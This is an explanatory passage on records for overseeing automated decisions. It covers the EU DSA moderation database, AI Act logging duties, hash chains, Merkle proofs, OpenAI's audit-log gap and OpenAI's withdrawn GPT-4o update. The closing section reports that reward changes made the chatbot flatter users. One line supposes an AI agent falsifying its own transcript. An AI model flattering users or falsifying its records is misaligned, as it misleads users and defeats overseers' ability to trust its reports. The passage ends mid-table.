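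In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would extract the totals from every transparency report, recalculate them from the database and flag any differences. They accept that this tests only whether a company's statements are consistent, since the company writes both the report and the database entries, so matching figures could still be wrong. To find out which of X's figures was right, an investigator would need evidence from closer to the moderation decisions, such as the work records of X's human moderators.

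Information from outside a platform can sometimes show that its reports are wrong. In a few hundred statements, Snapchat reported that it had acted on notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content. The list of appointments, which Snapchat did not compile, showed that no country had appointed any at that time. Snapchat had apparently confused them with an internal programme of the same name.

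### Did later filings fix the problems?

In their election study, Tessa and colleagues repeated several of these checks on the 573 million statements that the same eight platforms filed from late July to the end of October 2024, the last 100 days of the study period. X still marked 99% of its decisions as entirely manual, reported no delay and classified most of the content as synthetic media. The small differences from its first filings were well within what chance would produce. Tessa and colleagues did not report a new comparison of Meta's filings with its transparency reports, so it is unclear whether Facebook and Instagram have resolved the contradiction.

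The other fields had hardly improved. On average, a platform filed 42.7% of its statements under the vague category "scope of platform service" in the first period and 41.0% in the later one. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less than before, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

Some statements also contained simple errors. On 10 May 2024 TikTok filed about 12,000 statements that dated its moderation of content before the content was posted. These were only about 0.1% of TikTok's statements for that day, but a researcher who selected statements with unusual dates could end up with a sample full of them. The Commission could catch these errors by automatically rejecting statements whose dates are in the wrong order.

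Since then, the Commission has introduced standard templates for the transparency reports, which should make comparisons easier. According to Ranucci and colleagues, a 2026 preprint by Trujillo and two co-authors found that platforms still compiled their figures in different ways.

### Looking for an election in the data

Tessa and colleagues wanted to know whether the eight platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024. Most of the platforms had described special measures for the elections in the risk assessments the DSA requires. If those measures led to more or faster removals, the change might appear in the database.

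The researchers looked at the daily number of statements and the average delay between a post and the platform's decision, from March to October. Neither changed much around the vote. They also checked whether platforms had dealt with election posts only after the vote, which would have meant autumn decisions about posts from June and July, but found no general pattern of this kind.

They found one exception, on 11 September 2024, when LinkedIn took action against an unusual number of comments for election misinformation, most of them about 45 days old. The researchers could identify this episode because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to civic discourse and elections. When TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, its statements were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

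The study also dates several shifts in moderation volume and links them to events in the news, including new sanctions against Belarus and the worldwide computer failure of 19 July 2024. These links are weak evidence because important news breaks almost every day, so a researcher can find an event to match nearly any date.

The lack of a visible change doesn't prove that platforms did nothing. They may have limited the spread of harmful posts in ways that required no statement of reasons. They may also have removed more election posts but filed them under a broad category, where a small increase would be hard to see among millions of other decisions. Or there may have been few posts that needed removing.

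### What no entry can show

Even if platforms filled in every field honestly, the database would leave out much of what a reader needs to judge their moderation. Most importantly, it omits decisions to leave a post up. Article 17 applies to restrictions, so there is no entry when a platform reviews a post and finds it acceptable, or never notices it. Any log of violations has the same gap. Trujillo and colleagues could not calculate what share of posts each platform restricted, because the platforms don't publish how many posts they receive, so they had to use the number of logged-in users instead.

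The entries also omit the moderated content. The Commission excludes personal data, and an entry has no link to the post it describes. This protects users, some of whom would be embarrassed or endangered if the public could look up what a platform had removed. But it also prevents anyone from using an entry to check whether the decision was correct. Even if a reader looked up clause 2 and found an exception for fiction, the entry would not show that the picture came from a film.

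Readers have to rely instead on the category the platform chooses, and more than one is often accurate. Every post that breaks a platform's rule on violence also breaks its terms of service, so "violence" and "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" both apply. Ranucci and colleagues point out that the Commission's keywords overlap too. Age restrictions, for instance, appear under both the catch-all category and the protection of minors. If one platform reports more violations involving minors than another, it may have more of them or may label them differently.

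Ranucci and colleagues also used an AI model to sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the 17 categories. It assigned the catch-all most often, in 21% of cases, even though it had no legal risk to avoid. They suggest that the list's design may therefore be partly responsible for vague reporting. The test only weakly supports this, because a human annotator agreed with just 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a sample. The overlap in the Commission's keywords is better evidence, since anyone can see it by reading them.

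These gaps can hide a great deal. In an invented example, two platforms each handle a million posts in a month and remove 1,000 of them for violence. Both use the same standard text, so their entries are identical except for names and reference numbers.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals | 950 | 600 |
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 400 |
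| Violations left up | 150 | 4,400 |
| All violations | 1,100 | 5,000 |

The public can see only the first row, so no analysis of the entries could tell the two platforms apart. Platform A is wrong in 5% of its removals and misses 14% of violations, while Platform B is wrong in 40% and misses 88%.

To tell the two platforms apart, an auditor would need to read a sample of the removed posts and a sample of the posts that stayed up. In 1,000 randomly chosen posts that stayed up on each platform, she would expect to find four or five violations on Platform B and probably none on Platform A. However, finding none in a sample that size would not rule out a violation rate of 0.3%.

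### The case for the database

The Commission built the database so that regulators and researchers could compare platforms and follow their moderation over time, so it would be unfair to judge it only by whether it can settle individual cases. Before it existed, regulators and researchers mostly had to rely on totals covering six months or more, in whatever form each company preferred. *Record Sufficiency* criticises what the entries contain, but does not regard the missing appeal information as a defect in a database meant for transparency on this scale.

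The database has shown how much moderation takes place on shopping sites, a subject that had received little attention. Researchers could also recognise X's figures as implausible by comparing them with seven other social networks' answers to the same questions. A regulator could use such an anomaly to decide where to look first, even without knowing its cause.

This defence is weaker where the comparison depends on fields that platforms interpret differently. In the first 100 days, TikTok filed 1.36 statements per logged-in monthly user and X filed 0.008. The difference could reflect stricter rules, worse behaviour by users, more automation or different ideas of what to report. Trujillo and colleagues recommend making the keywords compulsory. Ranucci and colleagues would add a required field for the kind of rule, so that a seller who failed an identity check doesn't end up in a list of harms.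 Both changes would make the entries easier to compare, though platforms would still be describing their own decisions.

### What appeals add

An appeal adds some of the missing evidence, because the reviewer can look at the post. Under the DSA, users can complain to the platform, which must involve people in handling complaints, or take the dispute to an outside body. If a reviewer reverses a removal, that is evidence that the original decision was wrong. A reversal by an outside body is usually better evidence about the platform than the platform's decision to uphold its own removal, since the platform may be reluctant to admit mistakes.

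The share of appeals that succeed is easy to misread, however, because it can be higher on a platform that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two platforms each make 1,000 removals, of which 50 are wrongful on Platform A and 400 on Platform B. On Platform A, users appeal against 40 of the wrongful removals and 10 of the correct ones. On Platform B, where fewer people know how to appeal, they appeal against 100 wrongful removals and 100 correct ones. If reviewers always reach the right answer, Platform A reverses 40 of the 50 decisions appealed, or 80%, and Platform B reverses 100 of 200, or 50%.

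Dividing the reversals by all removals is more useful. If the reviewers are right, at least 4% of Platform A's removals and at least 10% of Platform B's were wrongful. The true rates in the example are higher, at 5% and 40%, because users didn't appeal against every mistake. The minimum is therefore close to the true rate for Platform A but far below it for Platform B. An auditor would need to check a random sample of removals to estimate the true rates.

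Appeals against removals also provide no information about violations that stayed up, because the person who posted them has no reason to complain. The database format has no field for appeals, so no one can use it to link an appeal to the original decision. A regulator who wanted to know which of the 1,000 identical entries were mistakes would have to ask the platform.

### Researchers' access to platform data

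Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers obtain public and non-public data from the largest platforms. The oversight paper by Tessa and colleagues proposes using this access to check the database. Researchers would obtain the posts a platform had moderated in a given period, use AI to classify the violations, reconstruct what each statement of reasons should contain, and compare these reconstructions with the statements the platform filed.

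This would be a form of tracing, which auditors use to test for omissions. It could reveal removals that a platform never reported, as well as false dates and doubtful categories. But it starts from posts that the platform moderated, so it would miss violations that stayed up. To find those, researchers would have to request a sample of all posts. The AI classifier would make mistakes, so people would need to check the cases where it disagreed with the platform. The platform would also supply the data and could falsify it, although it is harder to falsify millions of posts and their histories consistently than to choose a convenient label for each one.

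Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works in practice, and access has been hard to get. Researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that their project concerns systemic risks in the EU. The oversight paper describes application forms that are hard to find and platforms that answer slowly and vaguely. The Commission has since opened a central portal for requests, which the election study describes as a welcome way to compare statements with the posts they concern.

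### Enforcement

A platform that fails to submit statements risks an investigation and a penalty from national regulators or, if it is one of the largest, from the Commission. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and the election study lists X's lack of transparency among the reasons. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that X's claim to use no automation could count against it, because it is hard to see how a platform of that size could moderate properly by hand. By mid-2024 the Commission had reached a preliminary finding against X over access for researchers, not over false entries about automation.

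The other cases in the oversight paper also depend mainly on evidence from outside the database. The Commission investigated two questions that a statement of reasons has no field for: whether TikTok had assessed the risks of a reward programme before launching it, and whether the design of Facebook and Instagram encouraged addictive behaviour in children.

The Commission also opened proceedings against Meta over how Facebook and Instagram handled risks to civic debate and elections, including the June 2024 European elections. Tessa and colleagues found no signs of such problems in the 1.58 billion statements they analysed, though they had expected to.

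## The EU AI Act's logging duty and tamper-evident logs for language models

The DSA requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, but its public database has no field for the score, the threshold or the model version. Those details have to come from a company's own logs. Another EU law, the AI Act, will require companies to build logging into high-risk AI systems and to keep the logs. Article 12, the main provision, gives companies broad discretion over which events to record, and the technical standards that should guide them were unfinished in mid-2026. Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper-evidence, although researchers have designed tamper-evident logs that companies could use.

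### What high-risk systems must record

The Act treats a system as high-risk either because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing who can repay a loan, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the imaginary social network's picture filter would probably fall outside these rules.

The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the legal text, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications. They must also be able to record events relevant to how the provider (the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name) monitors it once it is on the market, and how the deployer (the organisation that uses it)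 monitors it in use.

For most systems, Article 12 names these purposes without listing the fields a log must contain. Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications. To review a rejection, an investigator would want the application, the score, the cut-off, the model version and the name of any recruiter who looked at the application. The provider might log all of these, or it might decide that error messages and daily averages are enough for monitoring. A regulator who disagreed would have to argue about what "relevant" means in Article 12.

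Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A job applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after being rejected might find that both the provider and the employer have already deleted the evidence. The duty covers only logs under a company's control. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold no logs and would need a contract that lets it obtain them.

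*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs can miss. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved every rejection, but not that she approved 200 of them in ten minutes without opening any of the applications. A company could record which applications she opened and for how long, but that would mean monitoring its staff closely.

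### Extra fields for remote biometric identification

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. These systems must be able to log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. In most cases the Act requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

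Suppose police scan 40,000 faces at a railway station and the software reports six matches. The log must be able to hold the six images, the watchlist and the names of the officers who checked the matches. If an innocent person was stopped, a court could look at the image and question those officers. The items specifically required do not include the similarity score, the threshold or the model version, so the court might not learn how weak the match was unless the provider recorded these under the Act's general logging duty.

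The list also doesn't require the other 39,994 images. This protects people the police had no reason to identify, but the log then can't show when the software failed to recognise a wanted person. To estimate how often the software misses someone, the police would have to test it with volunteers whose faces they had added to the watchlist.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late.

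The same regulation exempts many older systems. The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A scoring system that a private employer starts using in 2027 might therefore never come under Article 12 if its design doesn't change much.

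The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 for regulated products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery is treated separately, and the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Two standards are meant to specify the details of logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis, and the European standard EN 18229-1 connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Once the EU accepts a European standard for this purpose, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

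The May 2026 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing events to log, storage and retention, log protection, privacy and biometric identification. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as a different group of users. Both kinds matter to an investigator, because a scoring system trained on applications from engineers might work badly for nurses even if nobody had changed the software.

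Neither standard was final in early June 2026, according to Smith. ISO has since listed the international standard as in its final production steps. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry for its European edition, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adapt before the first high-risk duties apply.

### A logging design for language models

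In January 2026 Ojewale and colleagues published a more concrete design for systems built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. They want a company to record technical events and people's decisions in the same trail, from the first training data to the handling of complaints:

| Stage | Technical records | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Building the base model | Data sources and versions, training settings, test results | Approval to train, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
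| Choosing a base model | Name, version, supplier, restrictions on use | Who owns the project, intended and excluded uses |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of training data or prompts, what the tests covered | Approval for release, with conditions or waivers |
| Deploying it | Version in service, settings, safety filters, which users have access | Decision to go live, who may change or withdraw the system |
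| Running it | Amount of use, regular checks, filter activity, incidents | Who assessed an incident, what they decided and what they relied on |

A waiver is a decision to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. For instance, if a company releases a model before completing a safety test, the waiver would record who allowed this and why. Companies often leave such decisions in emails and support tickets, where an investigator may never find them.

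In one hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft notes after patients' visits, and doctors are supposed to check them. Months later, the patient safety office notices that follow-up after abnormal test results has often been late. The office could use the audit trail to find out which version of the assistant and which prompt template each clinic had at the time, whether a template changed before the delays began, and who approved the assistant's wider use. If the trail linked drafts to the final notes, the office could also count how often doctors accepted a draft with few edits. Staff would still have to read patients' charts to find out which follow-up each patient needed.

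The design has three layers. In the capture layer, code attached to the company's training, deployment and monitoring software logs each relevant event, and people enter approvals and waivers through a form. The store layer keeps the entries in order and makes later changes detectable. In the use layer, auditors check the log for changes, select the entries for one model or period, compare versions and export evidence.

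Every entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, so an auditor can trace a complaint to the right version and that version to its approval. A company could also require an approval entry before every deployment entry. Software could then search for deployment entries with no earlier approval, each of which would be either a violation or a gap in the log. The search would miss any deployment that was not logged.

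When several companies are involved in one system, they may not want to share their logs. Under the design, a model supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model file. The hospital could then check that it has the version the supplier tested, without seeing the supplier's training data.

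Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a free software library that implements part of this. A developer can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code to log the start and end of training, the settings and the test results. Another component logs requests to a running model. For each request, it stores the response time, hashes of the request and answer instead of the full text, and, optionally, a short preview.

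Ojewale and colleagues present the library as a proof of concept. Its log has no encryption or access controls, so a company that records sensitive information would have to add them. A busy service can also produce millions of entries, too many for people to read without tools that summarise them and flag anomalies. A system with several components needs compatible logs for each. The researchers leave it to future field studies to find out how auditors would use such trails and whether the trails would change how companies behave.

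### A hash chain worked by hand

The library protects its log with a hash chain. A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how this works. Suppose the social network's log contains three entries. A manager approves a threshold of 0.85 for removing violent pictures, an engineer sets it to 0.80 without permission, and the software then removes a picture that scored 0.86. Let the numbers 85, 80 and 86 stand for the entries, and calculate each hash like this:

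hash = last two digits of (7 × previous hash + entry's number).

The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses an agreed starting value, here 1. Its hash is 7 × 1 + 85 = 92. For the second entry, 7 × 92 + 80 = 724, so the hash is 24. For the third, 7 × 24 + 86 = 254, so the hash is 54.

The engineer later tries to hide his violation by changing 80 to 85 in the second entry. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 7 × 92 + 85 = 729, or 29, but the log still has 24. If the engineer replaces 24 with 29, the second entry passes, but the third now fails, because 7 × 29 + 86 = 289 gives 89 and the log has 54. He has to replace every hash from the changed entry to the end:

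| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves 0.85 | 85 | 92 | 85 | 92 |
| Engineer sets the threshold | 80 | 24 | 85 | 29 |
| Software removes the picture | 86 | 54 | 86 | 89 |

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash from that entry onward. The forged chain is then consistent, and an auditor who sees only the log can't tell that anything changed. Recomputing even a long chain takes a computer little time, so a plain hash chain offers no protection against someone with this control.

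The hash chain does protect the log if an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, already holds the original final hash. The outsider has 54 and the forged log ends in 89, so the change is obvious. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries beforehand, so the company can deposit a hash every hour without revealing its business. Entries written since the last deposit remain unprotected, so frequent deposits are better.

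The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so the engineer could easily find a different edit that produces the same hash. The library uses a standard function called SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has publicly reported finding two inputs with the same hash.

An outside copy is also needed to detect that someone has cut a log short. Without the third entry, the chain ends in 24 and passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but replaying a plain chain doesn't detect the removal of entries from the end. Anchoring the log to an external timestamping service, as they suggest, would solve this problem.

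A dishonest company could still keep two versions of its log and give the hash 54 to one outsider and 89 to another. The outsiders would notice only if they compared hashes, so it is safer to publish the hash where everyone sees the same value. Hashes don't help if an entry was false from the start, for example because an AI agent falsified its own transcript before the software hashed it.

### Merkle trees

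Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inconvenient. An auditor who holds only the latest hash has to replay every later entry to connect the one she is checking to that hash. In a log with a million entries, this could mean reading hundreds of thousands of other people's records.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The software hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. It then hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, which is a single hash for the whole log and the only one the auditor keeps.

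To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives her that entry and the hashes *d* and *ab*. She hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches her root, the log contains the entry in exactly that form. She can check this without seeing the other three entries.

Each extra hash moves the check up one level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A proof for a log with *n* entries therefore needs about log₂ *n* hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A log of a billion entries would need about 30.

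Merkle proofs would suit a log of decisions about people. A rejected job applicant could use one to check that the log contains her rejection and the score she was told, without learning anything about the other applicants. But a Merkle proof shows only that an entry is present. If the company had never logged her application, it would have no proof to give her, and she would notice only if she asked for one. The company could make such omissions easier to prove by giving every applicant a signed receipt at the time of the decision.

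### Proving that a declared rule was applied

A company may want to keep its decision rule secret but still prove that it didn't change the rule after seeing who applied. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment. For example, a bank adds a long random number to the text of its rule for approving loans, hashes the two together and publishes the hash in January. Nobody can work out the rule from the hash. If a court later orders the bank to reveal the rule and the random number, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The bank can't substitute a fairer rule, because it can't find one that produces the same hash.

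The commitment alone doesn't show that the bank used this rule for a particular customer. To show this, the bank can make two more commitments, one to the customer's data and one to its decision. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. This kind of mathematical proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A customer could check it without seeing the rule, and the public could check it without seeing her income.

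If the bank decides every case this way, it can prove that it applied the same rule to all customers. Its log would give much better evidence that the recorded rule was the one applied than an ordinary decision record, which only lists a rule.

Such a proof is no evidence that the rule is good. Suppose the bank refuses anyone from certain postcodes, and most people who live there belong to an ethnic minority. Every proof would be valid, even though the rule would discriminate against that minority. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) similarly disputes the claim that technical tools can ensure fairness better than transparency. She argues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code, so constraining the decision process cannot guarantee unbiased results.

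The bank could also prove properties of the rule, such as that changing a customer's recorded sex would never change the decision. This would help against direct discrimination, but someone has to think of each property beforehand, and the postcode rule would pass this test. The proof also doesn't show that the data are correct. If the bank recorded the wrong income, it could still prove that it had applied its rule correctly to that figure.

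### The cost of proving a model's answer

In principle, the same method works for a language model. The company commits to the model's internal numbers and then proves that this model produced a certain answer to a certain question. This is called a proof of inference, where "inference" means running a trained model. It would show whether the company had secretly replaced the model that regulators tested with a cheaper one.

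The difficulty is the amount of calculation. A language model with 10 billion internal numbers performs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word, so an answer of 500 such pieces takes about 10 trillion. The proof has to account for these operations, and that generally takes much more computing than running the model once. Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would therefore be very expensive.

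Similar computing demands have held back proofs about training. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an undated summary of a system that lets auditors ask questions about a model and its training data and receive proven answers without seeing either. Its developers called it a first step and wrote that they still had to reduce the computation it needed and extend it beyond logistic regression, a statistical method far simpler than a language model.

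It takes less computation to have a trusted auditor rerun the committed model on a sample of logged questions and compare the answers. Each check takes about as much computation as the original answer. The log has to include the full question, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices between possible words. Even then, different chips may round numbers slightly differently, and one changed word can alter the rest of an answer, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. The company also has to trust the auditor with its model, which it wouldn't have to do with a zero-knowledge proof.

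### OpenAI's missing audit events

None of these methods can protect an entry that never reaches the log, as a failure at OpenAI shows. OpenAI provides an audit log to organisations that build products on its models. The log records administrative actions, such as creating a key that gives a program access to the models, adding a user or changing a project's rate limit (the cap on how many requests it can send). It does not record the models' answers.

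In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers did not correctly set a configuration value that one of the new services needed to send entries to the log. The service carried out its customers' instructions as usual, but the record of them was lost.

The fault affected 18 types of event. OpenAI's alerts missed it because an unrelated problem had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. OpenAI opened an investigation on 19 February 2026 after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix two hours and 17 minutes later. The gap had lasted 81 to 110 days, depending on when in November it began.

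OpenAI then tried to reconstruct the missing entries from other data. Its cloud provider, Microsoft's Azure, had no detailed history of changes to the database, and OpenAI's internal copies were incomplete. OpenAI could restore many events only in part. The field showing who had acted, including the user, access key and internet address, was lost for all 18 event types. For six types of update, OpenAI could recover only the latest change to each item.

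These losses could matter a great deal in a security investigation. If an intruder raised a project's rate limit and restored the old value the next day, the reconstructed log would contain only the second change, with no name attached. An investigator might mistake it for routine maintenance.

A hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because the software can only chain the entries it receives. In the toy example, if the engineer's entry had never reached the log, the picture's removal would have directly followed the manager's approval. The removal entry's hash would have been 30, the last two digits of 7 × 92 + 86 = 730, and the chain would have been valid. An outsider holding that hash would have confirmed that nobody had changed the incomplete log.

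### Checks that could have found the gap

The simplest check is to count entries of each type and investigate a sudden drop. If events occur independently at an average rate of *m* per day, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*mt*). For an event that normally happens 20 times a day across all customers, the chance of a day with none is about two in a billion, so such a day would almost certainly indicate a fault. OpenAI has since added monitoring of this kind.

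Counting works less well for a small customer or a partial loss. A company that adds one user a month on average has about a 5% chance of adding none in three months, so an empty log would not be very surprising. If a service that normally sends 1,000 entries a day loses 5% of them, the drop of 50 is not much larger than the ordinary daily variation of about 32. Over a month, the missing 1,500 entries would stand out clearly if use of the service had not otherwise changed.

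Sequence numbers can reveal even one missing entry if the service numbers each action as it happens, before sending the entry to the log. If the log then receives 101, 102 and 104, entry 103 is missing. If the log instead assigns numbers on arrival, it will number the three surviving entries 101, 102 and 103, leaving no gap to reveal the missing one.

Sequence numbers might still have failed at OpenAI. If the new service had its own counter and none of its entries arrived, the log would have shown no gap in the numbers. To cover this case, the log needs a list of the services that should report to it, and each service should regularly send a message with its latest number, even when it has no new entries.

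Another check is to compare the log with a second source. Every access key in OpenAI's database should have a log entry for its creation, so a nightly program could look for keys that lack one. Auditors call this test for omissions tracing. It would have found unlogged new keys within a day, but not a key created and deleted between two checks. OpenAI is now adding the actor's identity to its database objects, which will give it another place to look if the log fails again. It also advises affected customers to check their own identity and change records, which are more independent because OpenAI doesn't produce them.

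Comparing related entries within the log would have been less useful. The affected types included invitations sent, invitations accepted and users added, which normally follow one another. One missing entry should be noticeable, but if the whole sequence is missing, the remaining entries look normal.

A company can also test the log by creating a dummy project through every service each hour and checking that the entry arrives with the right name on it. This test would probably have exposed OpenAI's fault on the first day. Customers can run the same test without access to OpenAI's systems.

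The strictest approach is to refuse any action that the software cannot log. This prevents unlogged changes, but a fault in the log would stop everyone's work. At OpenAI, this approach might have stopped a customer from deleting a stolen access key. A company could reasonably block risky actions, such as creating a new key, and allow protective ones, storing their log entries locally until the log recovers.

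Article 12 may not help much with this kind of fault, because it concerns what a system is technically able to record. A provider with a similar gap in its logs could argue that its system was always capable of logging and had merely been set up wrongly. A regulator might reply that a capability nobody had switched on did not provide the traceability the article requires. The draft standard's section on how companies should implement logging would be a sensible place to require checks for missing entries.

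### How much to keep

The easiest way to prepare for questions that can't be predicted is to log everything. The Therac-25's engineers could not have known that an operator's typing speed would matter, and a company running a chatbot can't know which conversation will lead to a complaint. If the bank in the mortgage example had kept only the time and model version, nobody could check what its chatbot had told the customer.

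People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A complete log of these conversations would attract thieves and be useful to an employer who wanted to watch its staff. The Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data that companies process because of the AI Act. Under that law, companies may collect only what they need for a stated purpose and must not keep it longer than necessary, so Article 12 doesn't allow them to store everything indefinitely.

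Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata, such as times and versions, rather than full text, removing or summarising personal details, and logging who views the log. As a compromise, the bank could keep only a hash of the chatbot's answer. If the customer has saved the answer, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that her copy is genuine, but the copy must be exact because changing a single character changes the hash. If she has not saved it, nobody can recover the advice from the hash.

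Hashing does not always hide the original data. An outsider who obtains the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing, as in a commitment, prevents this as long as that number stays secret.

This method also reduces the conflict between a permanent log and a person's right to have data deleted. Deleting text stored in the chain itself would break the chain. If the company puts only the hash in the chain and keeps the text and the random number elsewhere, it can erase both when someone is entitled to deletion, and the chain remains valid. Whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data may depend on what else the company holds, such as a customer number in the same entry.

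Storage is often a weaker objection than privacy. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and keeps its logs for six months. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the costs would be roughly as follows:

| What the company keeps | Size per request | Total after six months | Monthly storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 1 kilobyte | 1.8 terabytes | $37 |
| Full text | 20 kilobytes | 37 terabytes | $730 |
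| Pictures | 2 megabytes | 3,660 terabytes | $73,000 |

These figures leave out backups, security and the computing needed to search the records, which could easily cost more than the storage. Still, a company that handles mostly text would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford to keep the logs. The argument is much more plausible for a company that handles pictures, and especially video.

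A company can keep different kinds of data for different lengths of time. It could keep metadata for several years and full text for six months, and stop deleting relevant records as soon as someone complains. It could also keep the full text of a random 1% of conversations for longer. In the example, this would preserve 100,000 conversations a day, more than enough for an auditor to estimate how often the system makes common mistakes. But if a customer complained about a conversation more than six months old, there would be only a 1% chance that the company still had its full text.

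## Records of training choices: OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A bank that stores its chatbot's conversations can look up the mortgage advice a customer received, but it needs records of the model's training to find out how the chatbot came to give such advice. In April 2025, OpenAI had to explain why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company could list the changes behind the update and restore an older version, but its release process had not included a test for flattery.

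### What developers can record

Suppose a company trains an update to a chatbot. Its records might include these invented entries:

| Record | Entry | What a reviewer can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filters | 40,000 answers written by experts, duplicates removed | What did the model learn from? |
| Feedback signals | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from March | Whose opinions counted? |
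| Reward definition | 80% accuracy and helpfulness score, 20% clicks | What did training encourage? |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of steps, random seed | Can someone repeat the training? |
| Saved versions | A copy of the model every 500 steps | When did a behaviour first appear? |
| Test results | Maths 91%, harmful requests refused 98% | What did the company know before release? |
| Release approval | Name, date, objections considered | Who decided, and on what basis? |

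Developers call the saved versions checkpoints. They are unusually valuable records because someone can run them. If investigators write a new test in May, they can run it on a copy of the March model instead of relying on the March results, which cover only what was tested then.

Few companies publish much of this. Meta, an early exception, released the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion internal numbers, in 2022. The engineers recorded hardware failures, restarts from earlier checkpoints and cuts to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) when training became unstable. A reader can learn why they changed a setting on a particular day, but not how any particular document in the training data affected the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes more for its OLMo models, including the training data,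 code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can search the data or repeat part of the training. Outsiders studying a model like GPT-4o depend mainly on what OpenAI chooses to tell them.

### How the rewards changed

OpenAI gave two public accounts of the withdrawn update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but gave few details, and the programmer Simon Willison called the account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

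OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Developers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. In the last stage of training, OpenAI used several reward signals to rate the model's answers, and the result depended on which signals it used and how much weight it gave each one.

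The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

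Each change had looked beneficial individually. An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer:

| | Primary signal | User clicks | Reward if clicks count for 20% | Reward if clicks count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
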